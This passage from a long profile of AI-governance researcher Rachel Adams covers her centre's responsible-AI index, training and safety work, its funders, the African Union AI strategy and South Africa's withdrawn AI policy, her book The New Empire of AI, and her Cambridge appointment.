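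The indicator avoids the main weakness of the thesis, which grouped citizens examining the state with the state examining citizens. Here a welfare office becomes visible to the people whose claims it decides, and nobody else has to reveal anything. Adams can support this and still dislike transparency as a slogan. However, the indicator measures a legal requirement, and a state could pass a disclosure law but publish very little.

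The Index as a whole is harder to reconcile with Adams's earlier objection that the Open Government Partnership spread one definition of good government as though it had no author. Africa Portal's *Desgining a right based responsible index* (2022) describes an instrument that ranks countries against "universally applicable benchmarks". These benchmarks come from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and from the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Adams and colleagues partly answer the objection in the 2024 report, noting that all 193 UNESCO members adopted the recommendation after a consultation that represented the whole world, which is a decent defence of the benchmarks taken from UNESCO. Using researchers from each country also helps, although they fill in a questionnaire that somebody else designed.

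### How far to trust the numbers

The foreword to the 2024 edition came from the Paris Peace Forum. Its writer, who had once made an index, said that "no methodology is flawless" and compared the process to a sausage factory, but called this one solid. The Forum had given the project an award, so it was already inclined to favor it.

The biggest weakness is probably that the Index depends on what one person per country can find. *Invitation to Collaborate*, a call for research partners (Adeleke, 2025), estimated 20 hours of training and 40 to 60 hours of collection and review. A government that publishes everything on a well-kept website will look better than one that does the same work but files it on paper. "No evidence of implementation" may mean that nothing happened, or that nobody wrote it down. This probably lowers the scores of poorer countries more, and some of Africa's low score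 could be due to a shortage of documents. A second person's review catches careless answers but doesn't find documents the first person missed.

Adeleke also wrote in the call that partners in Europe and North America would be unpaid, because the Center was saving its funds for the Majority World and underrepresented regions. This is a fair way to divide a small budget, but if unpaid researchers search less thoroughly, the Index will understate what northern countries do.

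For these reasons, the broad pattern is more reliable than the ranks. A great many documents would have to be missing to close the gap between the Global North's average of 55 and the Global South's 27, but the gap between Norway's 74.66 and Italy's 72.71 could easily result from differences in how two people searched.

Adeleke states that the first edition of the Index informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, as does EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*. EWMI helps to run the Index, and neither source identifies a clause in either country's policy that came from it.

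### Courses, assessments and a survey

The Center now teaches mainly through the Observatory. In 2024 the Observatory ran a 12-week course on ethics and policy with the University of Cape Town for 20 people, and a one-week course on human rights with the University of Pretoria for 50 people from 20 African countries. The Center later added a course on the economics of AI with the University of the Witwatersrand. It also planned a free online course for 200 people but admitted more than 1,000.

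The readiness assessments for UNESCO have moved slowly. By the first annual report, the team had completed four of the nine country assessments and published two, for Kenya and South Africa. The other seven countries were Botswana, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda and Zimbabwe.

Elections were a stated priority for the Observatory, but it had produced little work on them by 2023. Since then, the Center has written a report with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on technology policy and democracy in five African countries. The Observatory's online journal, *The Algorithmic Review*, has also published an article on how African countries could deal with AI-generated disinformation during elections.

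The Observatory's best evidence comes from questions the Center wrote for the 21st annual round of the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the HSRC runs. Interviewers put them to 3,095 people aged 16 and over, and Junck and Imani Maliti published the results as *Beyond the Hype*. About two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, and an article by Junck and Adams reported that one in three had never heard of it. The sample was nationally representative and large enough to keep the margin of error for such figures to about two percentage points.

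This is a problem for anyone who, like Adams, wants AI policy to reflect public opinion. If most people don't know what the term means, responses to a consultation will come mainly from the minority who do, and they are unlikely to be the people Adams worries about. Adams concludes that the country needs more public education, and the Center hopes to repeat the survey elsewhere in Africa.

### The turn to AI safety

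In 2025 the Center took up AI safety, a field that wealthier countries have dominated. Its senior researcher Samuel Segun led a paper with many co-authors, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which covers disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime, job losses, environmental damage and threats to critical sectors. The paper argues that Africa's social and economic conditions may make these harms worse, and that the continent lacks the institutions to deal with them. It ends with a five-part action plan.

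The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security followed in October 2025. Adams leads it with Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that British and Canadian representatives spoke at the launch, where the Canadian funder described the Hub as one of 13 such labs worldwide. IT-Online reported that Shock told the audience that much of global AI safety work "has focused on existential risks", which he called important, while African concerns were neglected. According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, Adams wanted a locally relevant way to put the African Union's principles on peace and security into practice.

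The Hub uses fairly standard definitions of "safety" as making systems work reliably and "security" as protecting them from attack, but its research goes well beyond both. In one project, researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to build a register of the ways AI harms women and girls. The Index similarly criticises governments for treating safety as a technical problem while neglecting human harms.

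There is a good case for this. A woman whose neighbours are passing round a fake nude image of her has a safety problem now, and a register of such cases would give regulators evidence to work from. But a definition that stretches from cybercrime to lost jobs covers almost everything that could go wrong with AI, and a small team can't be expert in all of it. A local focus also doesn't remove the risks that Shock set aside. If a powerful system built elsewhere went badly wrong, Africans would be exposed too, and they would have had less say than most people over how its makers tested it.

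In February 2026, the Center helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of fifteen organisations that plans to gather evidence of AI harms and work with communities to assess the AI systems they use.

### Who pays

Canada's IDRC and the UK Foreign Office fund the Observatory, the Index and the Hub, the Center's three largest projects. The US aid agency USAID helped pay for the first edition of the Index but is not on the list of funders for 2025/26. The list also includes the Gates Foundation, Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's science ministry.

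The Index therefore ranks the governments that fund it. The UK came seventh in 2026, while Canada, with 55.17, fell well outside the top fifteen, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The 2024 report also carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of its funders. A subtler conflict arises because the Center helps African governments write AI policies and then scores them on whether they have one. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but someone outside the Center should check those of the countries it has advised.

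The Gates Foundation gave more than US$7.5 million to 50 projects using generative AI in poorer countries, and the Center led the experts who advised the projects on ethics and gender. The Center's report covered whether the tools were useful and safe, and what stood in the way of using them fairly. Nearly 70 authors later published research from the programme in *Nature Computational Science*. Adams has also sat on the foundation's committee on AI ethics and safety.

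Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, paid for *Tech Justice in Africa*, a study of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that places today's technology in a long history of extraction. It is the closest of the Center's commissioned reports to Adams's academic work. *Rethinking Norm Setting in Africa's Digital Present*, published by Tech Policy Press, praises the study for giving a more dynamic picture of how Africans live with technology.

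Work for technology companies raises harder questions. Meta's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey commissioned a report on how countries there could align their AI rules, after an earlier study of AI in Africa. Google commissioned model rules for testing AI and sharing data across borders, along with a training kit for African data protection authorities, which police how companies like Google handle personal data. Google also funded the first run of the economics course. The 2025/26 report discloses these commissions but lists both companies as partners, not as funders.

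Adams writes in the same report that the Center is becoming "rigorous, independent, globally connected". Many African regulators are short of money, and a training kit paid for by Google may be better than none. But a company can benefit from such work without changing the text, because it can choose which questions to fund. Two of the four members of the Center's international advisory board work for technology companies. One is at the software firm SAS, and the other, Ololade Shyllon, is a human rights lawyer who leads Meta's advocacy on privacy and data protection across the region.

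## Policy drafting, The New Empire of AI and the Cambridge post

Adams also helps governments write policy. Her best-known policy work is on the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which sets out what the Union and its 55 member states should do about AI up to 2030.

### How the African Union wrote its strategy

In 2019, ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked member states to form a working group on AI and look into a common African position. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021. By May 2022 the African Union's development agency was drafting a strategy, but it is unclear whether this was part of the same effort.

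The text that governments adopted took much less time. Ministers approved an outline in November 2023. The Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, then told the Commission, the Union's secretariat, to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a version ready for validation by May, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). UNESCO gave technical and financial support, according to the draft. The Executive Council adopted the final text in Accra on 18–19 July. Three months from consultation to adoption is fast for a continental strategy, and it gave people outside government little time to object.

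It is unclear how much of the strategy Adams wrote. It thanks more than forty contributors, nearly all listed with an institution, without describing their roles. Adams is listed last, one of three people with no affiliation. Stronger descriptions of her role come from her own organisation and from profiles. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Africa’s New AI Strategy* (2024) says that Adams and a researcher, Ayantola Alayande, were "deeply involved" in the drafting and consultation. The Center's first annual report calls Adams "co-lead drafter" and dates the appointment to August 2024, a month after the Council adopted the strategy. The date is probably a mistake, since the Union put the document on its website that month.

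Some of the strategy is easy to connect with Adams. It lists ubuntu among the values that AI ethics should respect, and damage to indigenous knowledge among the risks. It also describes the Observatory and says the Union will monitor progress with the help of "regional AI observatories" and a new African index of AI readiness. The Center runs an observatory and an index, so it could gain from this plan regardless of who wrote that passage.

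Other parts of the strategy fit Adams's earlier views less well. It calls for governments to adopt "agile regulatory instruments", but in 2020 she responded to a call for agile laws by saying that lawmaking is deliberately slow. Anyone drafting for 55 governments has to write what they will accept, so the strategy is a poor guide to Adams's own opinions.

It asks member states to:

- write national AI strategies and set up ways to govern AI
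- train AI specialists and keep them in Africa
- declare AI a national priority and raise money for it at home, including from companies
- support start-ups and young people's digital skills
- make flexible rules for the safety and security of advanced AI

The strategy is not binding. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy, and its section on resources includes no budget.

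### What has happened since

The timetable is slow. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for national strategies, fundraising, training and an advisory board. The Union plans to review progress in 2027 and begin the core projects in 2028.

The number of plans has certainly grown. In July 2024 the Union counted six members with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya and Nigeria have since published theirs, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds Zambia, which makes at least nine. In November, Whitehead reported that officials and development partners had reviewed Gabon's draft (*Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026). Zimbabwe's ministers approved a set of ethical principles the same month (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026). A draft strategy for the whole East African Community was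 also before ministers (Whitehead, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, 2026).

In *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, Williams (2026) presents several countries as turning the Union's continental guidance into national action, but the dates only partly support this. Rwanda published its policy in 2023, a year before the Union had a strategy. Nigeria released its strategy in August 2024, a few weeks after the meeting in Accra, so the committee that wrote it, which included Fola Adeleke, must have done most of its work earlier. Kenya fits this account better because its plan came out in 2025.

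Much of Kenya's plan is about infrastructure and skills. Williams reports a target of more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027, along with data centres, apprenticeships and an innovation lab for East Africa. Rwanda's policy also proposes a Responsible AI Office to coordinate public-sector pilots. Infrastructure and training are the easier parts of the Union's list to carry out, and the Index likewise found that African governments had done better on skills than on ethics.

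The Commission's own progress is harder to follow. Under the strategy, it was to write a five-year implementation plan and set up a public dashboard to track each country. In November 2024 Adams and Adeleke joined a three-day workshop on implementation with the OECD. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, the workshop led to an African Charter on Trustworthy AI. But in December 2026 Williams was still describing the implementation plan as a requirement of the strategy.

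In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examines 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, and argues that the Union asserts an African way of doing AI before it has the material conditions to sustain one. This is a fair criticism of a plan with no budget, but governments that waited for reliable electricity before making any AI policy would leave the decisions to others.

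A separate process might produce firmer rules. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, called on states to keep AI under human control and promised a study to develop standards. Adams and Adeleke contributed to the study as experts and attended a workshop in May 2024 to validate it. Adams had suggested a few years earlier that regulators should draw on African human rights law, and the study is the most direct attempt to do so.

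### South Africa's withdrawn policy

Adams joined a working group formed by the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, to lead the development of South Africa's national AI strategy. The Council also appointed her colleagues Adeleke, who chairs the group's work on trust and regulation, and Mark Gaffley.

South Africa's government issued an AI policy framework in October 2024, and on 10 April 2026 the communications department published a full draft policy for comment. It withdrew the draft sixteen days later, after News24 found that it cited academic journals that did not exist. DLA Piper puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more. In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the minister, Solly Malatsi, says the most likely explanation is that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody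 had properly checked. According to ITWeb, he made the withdrawal official in June.

It is unclear whether any of the working group's material went into the draft, and there is no evidence that Adams had anything to do with the references. She is not on the seven-expert panel Malatsi appointed to advise on a new version. MyBroadband's list of members includes Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, where Adams used to work, and Jabu Mtsweni of the Council that set up the working group.

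The department planned to send its revised policy to Cabinet by November 2026, according to CADE's *South Africa appoints expert panel to rewrite withdrawn AI policy draft*. It aims to publish the draft for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). On 24 November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* that President Cyril Ramaphosa had promised an action plan within 90 days, or by about late February. If both dates hold, the action plan could be ready while the public is still commenting on the underlying policy.

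### The G20 women's group

South Africa held the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2025. Adams sat on Women20, the official group that advises the G20 on gender equality and women's economic position. A May 2025 speaker's biography from ECOSOC, *Ms. Rachel Adams*, lists her as co-chair for "Education, STEM and the Digital Divide". Groups like Women20 send non-binding recommendations to G20 governments.

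The role shows how her work on gender had widened. In 2018 and 2019 she studied how Apple and Amazon had scripted their female voice assistants. By the time of the G20 appointment she had also co-written an analysis for the OECD on how AI policy could empower women in Africa. Access to training and technology is a less original subject than the scripting of voice assistants, but governments have far more control over it.

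### The New Empire of AI

Polity published *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* in November 2024, four months after the Union adopted its strategy. Adams was already writing it while at Research ICT Africa, when a Leverhulme Centre profile described a book about "the imperial forces at work in and through AI" and what it would take to decolonise the technology. The book continues the decolonial writing she began with her 2021 article. Its central claim is that AI is creating a new kind of empire, in which the benefits go mainly to the already powerful and inequality between countries grows.

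The phrase "in and through" distinguishes how companies make AI from what people do with it. Adams had already written about both, in her work on Africa's dependent place in the supply chain and on automated systems that sort people by race. If she is right about both, selling more AI to poor countries will not close the gap, because each sale also deepens their dependence. Those countries would need a say in how companies make AI and a share of what it earns.

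The African Union's strategy cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, or 6% of the continent's GDP. These figures can't both be right, since Africa's GDP is about $3 trillion, and 6% of that is about $180 billion. The strategy also cites PwC's 2017 forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which is only a rough guide. Africa has 18% of the world's people but would get only about a tenth of that gain if the $1.5 trillion figure is right, and about 1% if the 6% figure is.

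A gap of that size does not by itself prove that an empire exists. The strategy describes much the same "AI divide" and attributes it to Africa's lack of large datasets, powerful computers and trained people. On this account, Africa can catch up with help from foreign governments and companies. Calling the divide an empire makes the stronger claim that rich countries are ahead partly because of what they take from poor ones, and that they have the power to keep things that way.

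The two accounts also lead to different recommendations. A data centre that an American company builds in Nairobi is good news if the problem is a shortage, but if the problem is an empire, whether it is good news depends on who owns it, who sets the prices and whether Kenya could switch to another supplier. These questions seem to me the most useful thing about the word "empire", since a government can ask them before signing a contract, whatever it thinks of colonial theory.

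The word "empire" is less apt for how the arrangement came about. European empires ruled by force, whereas African governments are competing for AI investment, and the strategy Adams helped draft recommends that they seek it. Adams could reply, as she could about the Open Government Partnership, that people often consent to arrangements designed by others. But a country with few alternatives is in a different position from one occupied by an army, and has different ways out.

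Adams is working on a follow-up about AI, development and geopolitics, according to a Connected Life profile for a conference at the Oxford Internet Institute.

### Adams's position in 2026

Adams's message in the Center's second annual report is milder than the book's title. She writes that people with the greatest technological power should not be left to shape AI on their own, far from those it affects most. The future of AI, she says, "must also be shaped" by people who understand inequality, weak public infrastructure, exclusion from global markets and uneven access to rights and remedies. With "also", she asks for these people to be included without asking for those who now shape AI to be removed. The message does not mention empire or colonialism. Annual reports are partly for funders, though, so the milder tone may reflect the audience rather than a change in her views.

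On AI safety, Adams writes that the Center has expanded its work on what safety "means in African contexts", and points to its paper on an African safety agenda and to the African Hub. She does not discuss catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of a very capable system, and it is not her main concern. The African Union strategy that she helped to draft does address such risks. It directs the Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI", hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and commission African-led research on long-term risks.

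### The Leverhulme Centre

Adams was connected with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence long before she ran it. The Centre's site carried a profile of her when she was still at Research ICT Africa. Profiles from around the time of the book list her as a research associate at the Centre, and ECOSOC's May 2025 biography lists her as a "Senior Research Fellow". The change may reflect a promotion or just a looser use of titles.

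She became research professor and executive director in January 2026. The Centre opened in 2016 with money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and brings together people from different disciplines to study how AI affects society. It belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. In the institute's announcement, Adams said that the Centre had "set the global standard" for this kind of research and that she wanted AI to serve the public interest.

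Stephen Cave remains the Centre's academic director and is also co-director of the Institute. The announcement doesn't specify how he and Adams, the executive director, divide responsibilities. An executive director normally handles staff, money and partnerships while an academic director oversees the research. The Institute's staff page is consistent with this, since it lists the Centre's "director" email address for Adams. But she is also a research professor, so she presumably has some say in the research.

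The Centre's name has an awkward history for Adams, who wrote *The New Empire of AI*. The Trust's money came from the soap manufacturer William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, whose company used forced labour on its palm oil concessions in the Belgian Congo. This history is a good example of what Adams means when she says that colonial wealth still shapes who gets to produce knowledge, though it doesn't reflect on the quality of the Centre's work.

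### Current affiliations

Adams stayed at the Center when she went to Cambridge. She signed its 2025/2026 annual report as chief executive, and a Globethics profile written after April 2026 lists both jobs. She also advises the UK Foreign Office and the Gates Foundation, which both fund the Center's work. The roles below come from 2026 profiles unless another date is given.

**Employment**

- Research professor and executive director, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, University of Cambridge (since January 2026)
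- Founding chief executive, Global Center on AI Governance (since 2024)

**Honorary and academic roles**

- Honorary research associate, The Ethics Lab, University of Cape Town
- Adjunct associate professor in law, University of Cape Town (listed in May 2025, but not in the 2026 profiles)

**Advisory roles**

- Globethics, an ethics foundation: adviser to the board during 2026, and board member from 1 January 2027
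- UN Development Programme: expert or advisory board member
- UNESCO, the UK Foreign Office, the Gates Foundation and the Global Partnership on AI: expert or advisory board member
- World Economic Forum: advisory board member (listed in May 2025; the Forum's own profile of Adams doesn't name a board or council)
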